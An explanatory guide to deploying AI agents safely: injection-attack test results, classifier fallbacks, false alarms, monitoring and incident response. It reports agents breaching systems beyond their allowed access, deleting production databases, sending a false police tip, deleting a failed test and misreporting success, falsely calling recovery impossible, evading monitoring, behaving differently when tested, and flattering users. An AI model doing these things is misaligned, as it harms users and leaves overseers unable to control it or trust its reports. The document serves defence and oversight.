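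| Test | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without | Scenarios broken, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

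In both coding tests, the probes reduced successful attempts by a little over three-quarters. But the stronger attacker broke 36 scenarios, only two fewer than before, because it had 200 attempts at each and needed only one success. If every attempt had an independent 12.80% chance of success, the chance that all 200 would fail would be less than one in a hundred billion. For a scenario to have a 50% chance of remaining unbroken, the success rate would have to fall to about 0.35% per attempt.

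The attempt rate is more useful when an attacker gets one chance at each of many agents, as with a hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. The scenario count matters more when someone can keep trying against the same agent. A deployer can prevent much of this repeated trying by suspending a session after a few suspicious events. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attacker had only three attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 92% without the probes and 34% with them.

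These success rates are probably much higher than a deployer would see in practice, because Gray Swan had optimised its attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats the result as a stress test. The browser result may instead understate the risk, because its attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and adaptive attackers can beat defences that developers have tested only on fixed attacks. The two successful attacks in the computer test are too few to show whether the probes help.

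### When one safeguard weakens another

Every successful coding attack in these tests succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a classifier meant to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. When the classifier flags a request, most of Anthropic's products send it to Opus 4.8, which is less capable of cyberattacks. Many of the coding scenarios triggered this fallback, and Opus 4.8 was much easier to fool with injected instructions.

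In the first coding test without probes, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, which implies that nearly nine in ten attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself in that test, and again none of the attacks succeeded.

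The classifier decided which requests each model received, so this is not a clean comparison of the two. The requests that looked most like cybersecurity may also have contained the most effective attacks. But the browser test shows a similar pattern. About 16% of attempts fell back to an older model, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. Twenty of the 21 were against Opus 4.8, which may have been especially vulnerable because the attacks were developed on the closely related Opus 4.7.

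Fallback did not raise the failure rate in Gray Swan's separate benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks. One of 1,653 runs failed on the fallback model (about 0.06%), compared with four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1 (about 0.07%). The problem therefore depends on the attacks and the task, and a deployer who runs only one kind of test could easily miss it.

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on its alignment audit with fallbacks than without them, because the older models answered some misuse requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. This does not necessarily mean more harm, because the older models may be less able to give dangerous help.

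*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a news report from The Decoder, explains that the API blocks flagged requests by default, while Anthropic's apps notify the user and switch models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* adds that API customers can enable a fallback that retries the request on Opus 4.8. A refusal is probably safer for an agent that reads email from strangers, but a homework tutor may be better off with an answer from an older model. A deployer that enables a fallback should test that route as thoroughly as the main one and record which model answered. Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find it.

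### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 inputs is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

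About 9% of alarms are genuine. Catching every harmful input would raise that share only to 9.1%, because harmless inputs, which are the majority, trigger nearly all the alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of genuine alarms to 49%.

The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. With a 1% false-positive rate on Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful and the method caught 78% of them, about 7% of its alarms would be genuine. The share it actually catches could differ, because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes.

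Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the classifier in the first example blocks everything it flags, it turns away about 10.5 honest users for every harmful input it stops. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if the average harm costs more than 10.5 times as much as a mistaken block. If the harm is a $40 refund, a mistaken block must cost less than about $3.80, and losing a regular customer could easily cost a shop more than that. Instead of blocking flagged customers, the shop could ask them to confirm their order number, which takes an honest customer only a few seconds.

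Running a second check on flagged inputs can also help. If it confirms 95% of the genuine alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, about 90 genuine alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 64% are genuine. However, the two checks together miss about ten harmful inputs instead of five. The gain is also smaller if both checks tend to flag the same harmless inputs.

### What false alarms cost biology users

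When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the company had no classifier precise enough to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Waiting for one would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

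The Decoder reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. That figure is an average across every kind of use, so it is a poor guide to any one product and would have been nearly useless to a company building a biology tutor on the model.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports from some users that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped partway through a task. A false alarm can therefore waste all the work an agent has already done on a task.

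In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained it with new data. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products, and questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through far more often. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmful requests, if any, now get through.

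Mistaken blocks were defensible in that case because each one sends a student to a slightly weaker model, while a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. The trade-off looks less favourable for a classifier described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company added in June after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the block probably prevented little harm. However, Anthropic had another reason to act. The US government had imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report, and those controls led the company to suspend the model for everyone.

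*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a study of how often the classifier blocks harmless academic questions, points out that deployers can't adjust a provider's classifiers and that the provider can retune them without changing the model. A health app might therefore start refusing ordinary questions overnight, even though neither its own code nor the model's name has changed. Running a few dozen typical questions every day would reveal this quickly. The deployer could then switch models, enable a fallback or apply for one of the provider's trusted-access programmes.

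### Can a guard model follow a shop's own rules?

Many guard models learn to detect a fixed list of risks, such as violence or self-harm, that doesn't include a business's own rules, such as a shop's returns policy. Newer ones accept a written policy along with the conversation and identify which rules the conversation breaks. A deployer can then change the guardrail by editing the policy.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies averaging about 21 rules each. At the easiest level, a model can judge each rule on its own, but the policies also include related rules that don't apply. The second level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, a shop might ban returns of opened goods unless they are faulty. The third level rewrites the policies with invented concepts, so the model can't rely on what it already knows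 about safety.

The study covered ten leading language models and five guard models. The best of them, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

This standard is strict, because a model that judged each of 21 rules independently with 97% accuracy would get the whole set right only about 53% of the time. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been right about most individual rules. By the same rough calculation, the scores at the harder levels correspond to about 95% and 91% accuracy per rule. A filter that only has to decide whether to block a reply might do better, because it doesn't need to know every rule the reply broke. But at 91% accuracy per rule, a model checking 21 rules would make about two mistakes per conversation.

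Real policies seldom contain wholly invented concepts, so the first two levels are more relevant to most deployers. Returns policies often include exceptions, and exceptions lowered the best score by almost 19 points. A shop can avoid some of these mistakes by giving the guard model fewer rules to interpret. Ordinary software can count the days since purchase and check whether the item was on sale, leaving the guard model to judge whether the customer described a fault. Organising the policy more clearly also improved results in the study.

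### Layers that fail together

With several guardrails in place, it is tempting to multiply their failure rates. If a probe misses 10% of attacks and a tool-call check also misses 10%, the two together would seem to miss 1%. That holds only if their mistakes are independent. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose 5% of attacks look so much like ordinary work that both layers miss them. To miss 10% overall, each layer must also miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. Even if those remaining mistakes are independent, the combined miss rate is:

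0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 5.3%

That is more than five times the estimate from simple multiplication.

Results for the stronger coding attacker give some evidence of this effect. Adding probes reduced its success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, so about 20% of the successful attacks remained. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the attacker much better on its own, but probes reduced the success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%, so 81% remained. (Both models had extended thinking on.) Applying the 20% figure to Sonnet 5 would have predicted a success rate of 3.9%, about a quarter of the actual rate. Attacks that get past Sonnet 5 may also be harder for a probe to detect, or the probes may work less well with that model. Either way, a deployer can't assume that a guardrail will stop the same share of attacks on every model. Adding probes also changed which model had the lowest attack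 success rate, from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1.

Anthropic argues that an attack on a product with auto mode would have to defeat two layers independently, because one checks the data coming in and the other checks the actions going out. Checking at different points should make the layers less likely to miss the same attacks, but they still could, for example if both were trained on similar attacks. The browser test results are only for the two layers combined.

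Layers are less likely to fail together when they rely on different information. A refund cap in the payment service doesn't depend on the conversation, so no wording there can raise it. A human approver adds much less protection if they see only the assistant's summary. If an attacker tricks the assistant into paying the wrong account and the summary shows the right one, the person will probably approve the payment. The approval screen should show the amount and account number from the payment request itself.

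A deployer can measure how much two layers' failures overlap by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against both together. If each layer alone misses 10% of attacks and the pair misses 5%, adding the second layer has halved the failures. If the layers failed independently, the pair would miss only 1%, a tenfold reduction.

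## What does production monitoring find that testing missed?

Deployers write tests and guardrails for the failures they expect. Monitoring can find others because it covers what real customers asked and what the assistant did in response. Deployers can also check their test results against this data.

Safety test results can mislead in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved as agents in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look less safe than it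 is.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody can correct a test score for the effect by a fixed amount.

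### What to record

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combine the results with a review of 87 papers. They divide the subject into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Participants complained that it is often unclear what exactly to monitor. For a refund assistant, a useful record would include:

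| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and the documents the application retrieved |
| Output | What the assistant told the customer |
| Tool calls | The refund amount and account requested, and the payment system's response |
| Versions | The model, system prompt and returns policy in use at the time |
| Outcome | Whether the refund stood or staff later reversed it |
| Complaints | What the customer reported afterwards, with the order number |

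It is easy to leave document versions out of the log. Suppose the assistant has been quoting an old 60-day returns policy, and the shop finds out when a customer complains. If the log shows which version of the policy each answer came from, the shop can find everyone who got the wrong answer and write to them before they send anything back. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also recommends measuring how long outdated text stays in an application's document collection after someone issues a correction.

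The shop's chats, payments and returns are probably in three separate systems, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. An order number in every record lets staff connect a conversation with its outcome. The shop also has to keep chats long enough to investigate complaints. The customer whose kettle the returns desk refused would complain 35 days after the chat, so the evidence would be gone if the shop deleted chats after 30 days.

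Totals can reveal problems that a single conversation can't. Suppose an assistant handles 100 refund requests a day and normally approves 70% of them, but approves 76% after a model update. Chance alone can move the daily rate by up to about nine percentage points either way, so one day at 76% shows little. Over a week, that margin falls to about 3.4 points, which is less than the six-point increase. Someone should then check whether the update caused the increase or customers simply had better claims that week.

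### Checks that block and checks that come later

A check that can block an answer or payment has to finish before either is sent, so it delays honest customers and can use only what has happened so far. A check that runs afterwards can cover the whole conversation, use a slower and more capable model, and compare many accounts. It might find that ten customers have asked for refunds to the same bank account, even though each request looked ordinary.

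By then the money may be gone. The shop should therefore choose between the two kinds of check based on how soon the harm becomes permanent. If refunds go out in a batch at midnight, the shop can still cancel a bad one after a check at 6 p.m. The same check would be too late if the assistant had already read out another customer's address.

Either kind can combine several methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying simple rules to everything, such as flagging payments far above the usual amount, and using a slower language model only for risky or ambiguous cases. People can then review what remains, along with a sample of the conversations that weren't flagged.

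### How many conversations to read

Suppose an application has 100,000 conversations a month and 50 of them go wrong. If each conversation has a 1% chance of selection for review, the chance that the reviewers see even one of the failures is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

On average, reviewers see one failure every two months. They would need six months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then about 300 conversations would have gone wrong. To reach 95% within one month, the deployer would have to review about 5,800 conversations, or 5.8% of that month's total. At two minutes each, that would take more than 190 hours.

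The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise 80%, the monthly chance falls from 39% to 33%.

Targeted review can find many more failures with the same effort. A 1% random sample contains about 1,000 conversations. The deployer could instead read 1,000 that ended in a complaint, a reversed payment or an unusually large refund. If those include 30 of the month's 50 failures, reviewers would find 30 instead of an average of 0.5.

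The other 20 stay hidden as long as the selection rules stay the same, so some random review is still worthwhile. Reading 200 random conversations a month gives a 95% chance of catching any given problem that affects at least 1.5% of them, including one nobody had thought to look for. It will usually miss much rarer problems. Random review is best for finding common problems nobody expected, and targeted review is best for finding rare ones that leave a recognisable trace.

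*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe cases of an agent overselling its success, and about 2% contained severe cases of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests had been converted. Transluce develops a tool for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding problems, but a company could check its own sessions. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of about 150 would have a 95% chance of including a case. The reviewer would need to compare the agent's summary with the files it changed, because the summary alone would suggest that the work had succeeded.

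Some behaviour is too rare for testing to catch reliably. For example, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. At that rate, a test with 300 cases would have at most a 3% chance of including an example, while a million completions could include up to 100.

### Searching old records

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six affected runs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's note *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The earliest dated from April. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six.

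SecurityWeek reports that this review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search that narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review.

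Few deployers will search on that scale, but any of them could overlook a batch of records. A shop can guard against this by comparing the number of refunds in its payment system with the number in the assistant's log. If the payment system shows 3,000 and the log shows 2,700, reviewing the log can't reveal faults in the 300 missing refunds.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

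| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
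| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and uncover the agents' activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

The alert that led to a full investigation came about seven weeks after the first observation. Another team had seen signs in May that the agents were communicating, but the people handling the July 5 incident did not know the extent of it. Hugging Face published its account three days before OpenAI's final alert.

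OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

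For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A retailer could adopt the same rule for its refund tool, because delaying refunds for half an hour does little harm, while a fault could pay out money all night. The rule would work poorly for minor alerts, since most of them are false.

### A false tip to the police

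Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several less serious cases, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police website.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to July 18. It was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic may have found the tip earlier, so it went unnoticed at the company for at most 81 days. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its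 internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The test's instructions banned purchases and logins, among other things, but not every form submission. A monitor that looked only for breaches of those instructions could have missed the tip. A deployer can set a simpler rule based on the agent's purpose. An agent that only needs to read web pages should never submit a form, so any submission can trigger an alert.

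These events are poor evidence of how often ordinary products fail, because the laboratories' cybersecurity tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could cut its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. But a deployer can easily make the same detection mistakes by leaving some activity unmonitored, losing track of records, or failing to pass a warning to the person who could act on it.

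### Treating failure as normal

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should expect these applications to fail in normal operation. No substantial software is free of defects, and because a language model's answers vary, engineers cannot give the formal guarantees they can sometimes give for ordinary code. Conventional software also tends to fail visibly, for example by crashing, while an assistant that gives a wrong answer appears to be working normally.

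They see gaps in three alternatives to monitoring. Red teaming happens at intervals and covers only the attacks that testers imagine. Guardrails examine individual inputs, outputs or actions and can miss a problem that spans several stages. Alignment helps, but no model is perfect. They therefore want deployers to monitor applications continuously, much as security teams monitor a company's computers, and to have a plan for containing and fixing any problems.

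The paper contains no experiment, so the case for monitoring depends on how much harm early detection prevents. Monitoring is most valuable when a failure repeats. If an outdated policy costs customers $4,800 a month and the shop takes six months to notice, customers lose $28,800. If the shop notices after half a month, they lose $2,400. Paying a reviewer $30 an hour to read conversations for 33 hours a month costs about $6,000 over the same six months, far less than the $26,400 customers save.

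Monitoring helps much less with a single irreversible mistake, such as an agent deleting a company's only backup. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that deployers should expect failures, but they go too far in calling the lack of monitoring, rather than the limits of today's models, the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment. Better models also reduce the number of mistakes that monitoring has to find.

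Their scheme lists 43 ways an application can fail or be attacked, and monitoring all of them would also take a lot of attention. If each had a monitor that raised one false alarm a week, and each alarm took ten minutes to dismiss, someone would spend about seven hours a week dismissing them. Many of the monitors would be irrelevant to a shop. For example, checking whether one customer's data remains in a graphics processor's memory is a job for whoever runs the model. Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring altogether because of the cost, and that qualified staff are hard to hire. A small deployer should start with the few failures that would do the most harm to it or its customers.

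Logs can also cause harm. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly, but the logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text, where unauthorised staff can read them. The deployer should remove such details before saving the record and restrict who can open it. Removing too much makes the log useless, because staff can no longer connect a chat with a refund. Replacing each customer's name with a random code keeps that connection, although someone may still identify the customer from the times and details of their activity.

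### What the provider and the deployer can see

A provider can see patterns across its customers. If an attacker tries the same trick once on each of 1,000 shops, each shop has one odd conversation among thousands, while the provider has 1,000 similar ones. The provider can also tell whether a problem began for many customers after a model update.

The deployer sees what happened afterwards. In the kettle case, only the shop knows that its returns desk turned the customer away. Rao and colleagues cite transparency research that found developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they learn.

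Customers know things that neither company does, but their reports aren't a representative sample. Workshop participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Complaints are therefore useful for choosing which conversations to review, but not for estimating a failure rate. People outside the conversation may also notice a problem, as Hugging Face did, so a deployer should give them an obvious way to report it.

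Privacy terms can stop this information from reaching the provider. Logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot legally share without consent, and a provider's promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing what it sees. If a contract requires the provider to delete conversations immediately, the provider can still run checks while the model is answering, but it cannot search past conversations when someone discovers a new kind of failure. Anthropic found the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. If the provider keeps no transcripts, the deployer's log may be the only record left to search.

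## What has to happen after a failure, and who can do it?

Suppose a reviewer at the shop notices that its assistant has sent three refunds to the same unfamiliar bank account. The shop has to confirm the failure, contain it, preserve the records, find the cause, tell the people affected, repair the damage and add the case to its tests. The model provider can help with most of this, but the shop has to take the most urgent steps itself.

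### From the first report to a new test

Staff confirm the failure by comparing the chats with the orders and payment records. They shouldn't rely on the assistant's account of what it did. The provider can't see the payments, but it can check whether other customers have reported similar problems since a model update.

Containment means stopping further harm. The shop can withdraw the refund tool and leave the assistant answering questions, revoke the credentials the tool uses, return to an earlier version of the prompt, documents or model, or switch the assistant off. The provider has less targeted options, such as suspending the shop's account or withdrawing a model for everyone who uses it.

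A shop can often afford to withdraw a tool before anyone is sure what went wrong. If an employee who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to check a refund, each check costs $1. If a wrong refund costs $40 and the employee would catch it, manual checking pays for itself once more than one refund in 40 is likely to be wrong. But the shop shouldn't rely on the assistant to fix its own mistakes. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then add to the damage by acting on it.

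Before editing the prompt or the documents, the shop should copy the versions in use when the failure happened, along with the chats and tool calls, and suspend any automatic deletion. The provider may have records the shop lacks, but it may not keep them for long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policy.

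Finding the cause can require evidence from both companies, because the shop has the payment log and the provider knows what changed in the model. Only the shop knows which customers lost money, so the shop has to tell them. A provider that finds a fault in its model should tell deployers, who may otherwise waste days searching their own products for it. The law may also require a report to an authority.

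Repair includes paying customers back as well as changing the application. The shop can restrict its refund tool the same day, but only the provider can retrain a closed model. Both can add the failure to their tests, and they should run the new test many times. If the fault appeared in 5% of runs before the repair, then by the rule of three it takes about 60 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has dropped.

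### A rollback the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

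The missing control was a separate development database. Lemkin had assumed there was one, but the agent was working directly on the live records, so their only protection was the agent following its instructions.

When Lemkin noticed the loss and asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts from July 18 that describe the previous day's deletion and the recovery, so the data was back within about a day. According to the technology news site The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that included database changes, so a user who checked it would have had a better answer than the agent's.

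On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. On August 1, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now read the company's documentation. Separating the databases is the stronger repair because it keeps a mistake in development away from customers' data, whereas access to documentation makes a false answer about recovery less likely. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy for most apps.

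Replit has also changed its recovery procedure. A rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, and restoring the production database takes a separate procedure. Someone who followed Lemkin's case and only pressed the rollback button would recover the code but not the customer records. Deployers should therefore rehearse a recovery from time to time, especially after their supplier changes the product.

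The Stack doubts that a hastily built project counted as a production system, and notes that Lemkin didn't publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without those, outsiders can't establish why the agent ran the command.

### Nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental companies, had a separate staging environment, a copy of its system for trying out changes. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working there when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent searched for another credential and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.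 The agent deleted the production database and the backups that Crane could see with one request, in nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes. The next morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

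On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. The copy that PocketOS needed was at Railway, its host, while Anthropic and Cursor had supplied the model and the agent. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, Leib (2026) quotes both sides as saying that restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in contact with Crane. Most of the delay therefore came before the technical work began. A small company can't speed up its host's repair, but it can find out in advance whom to call at a weekend and what backups the host keeps.

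Railway's off-site disaster backups were the control that worked. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Users had 48 hours to undo a storage deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

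Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. They agree that this token could do far more than its job required.

### Separating the causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Applied to PocketOS, the framework suggests these possibilities:

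| Type of cause | What it covers | Possible cause at PocketOS | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Features that stay the same across uses, such as training, the system prompt and the software around the model | Cursor's software let the agent run the command without approval | Logs from Cursor's checks; the system prompt; a history of recent changes |
| Contextual factor | The task, tools and information in the particular case | The token could delete production data, and the API asked for no confirmation | The token's permissions; Railway's record of the request |
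| Cognitive error | A mistake in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent treated the storage as part of staging only | The agent's inputs, reasoning and actions before the deletion |

"Cognitive" describes visible faults in what the agent does, and Ezell and colleagues stress that the word doesn't imply a human-like mind. The categories can overlap, but they are meant to help investigators find repairs, so it is rarely worth arguing over which one a cause belongs to.

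The best-known evidence in this case is the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question. Such explanations can be false, as when Replit's agent gave a confident but untrue account of a deletion it had made. Reasoning recorded before the agent ran the command would be better evidence, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

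Those earlier records would also affect the choice of repair. If nothing the agent had read identified the storage as production, clearer labels might have helped. If the agent had read that it was production storage and deleted it anyway, labels would have made little difference, and Anthropic would have more reason to look at the model's training. The instructions could also have been clearer. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, but the agent deleted the storage through Railway's API. A reasonable employee would still understand that the rule covered both.

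PocketOS could act before settling any of this, because a token limited to web addresses would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent's reasoning. A deployer can usually reduce permissions on the first day and investigate the model later.

### Withdrawing an update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had to withdraw a whole model in spring 2025. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

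| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | Early usage and user feedback make the problem clear; late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins returning to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The faulty model was therefore in use for up to five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Changing the system prompt reduced much of the harm within hours. Returning to the old model took longer but removed the cause.

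Monitoring caught this failure after testing before launch had missed it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and in a small trial people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the trial results. The company later called this the wrong decision and added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

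In an early assessment published four days after the rollback began, OpenAI said the likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI could end the incident without a full explanation because it still had the old model.

### What pinned versions solve

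OpenAI was both provider and deployer, so it could change the model and ChatGPT's instructions together. Other companies that used its models had fewer options. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a model name, chatgpt-4o-latest, that pointed to whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. An application that used this name would presumably have received the sycophantic update without its deployer changing anything.

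Imagine that a company's health coaching app used that name and, on Friday, started praising users who planned to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't announced the update, so the company would probably look first for a fault in its own prompt. Sunday's repair wouldn't help, because it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which applies only to ChatGPT. The company would have to write its own correction, switch to another version or wait for OpenAI.

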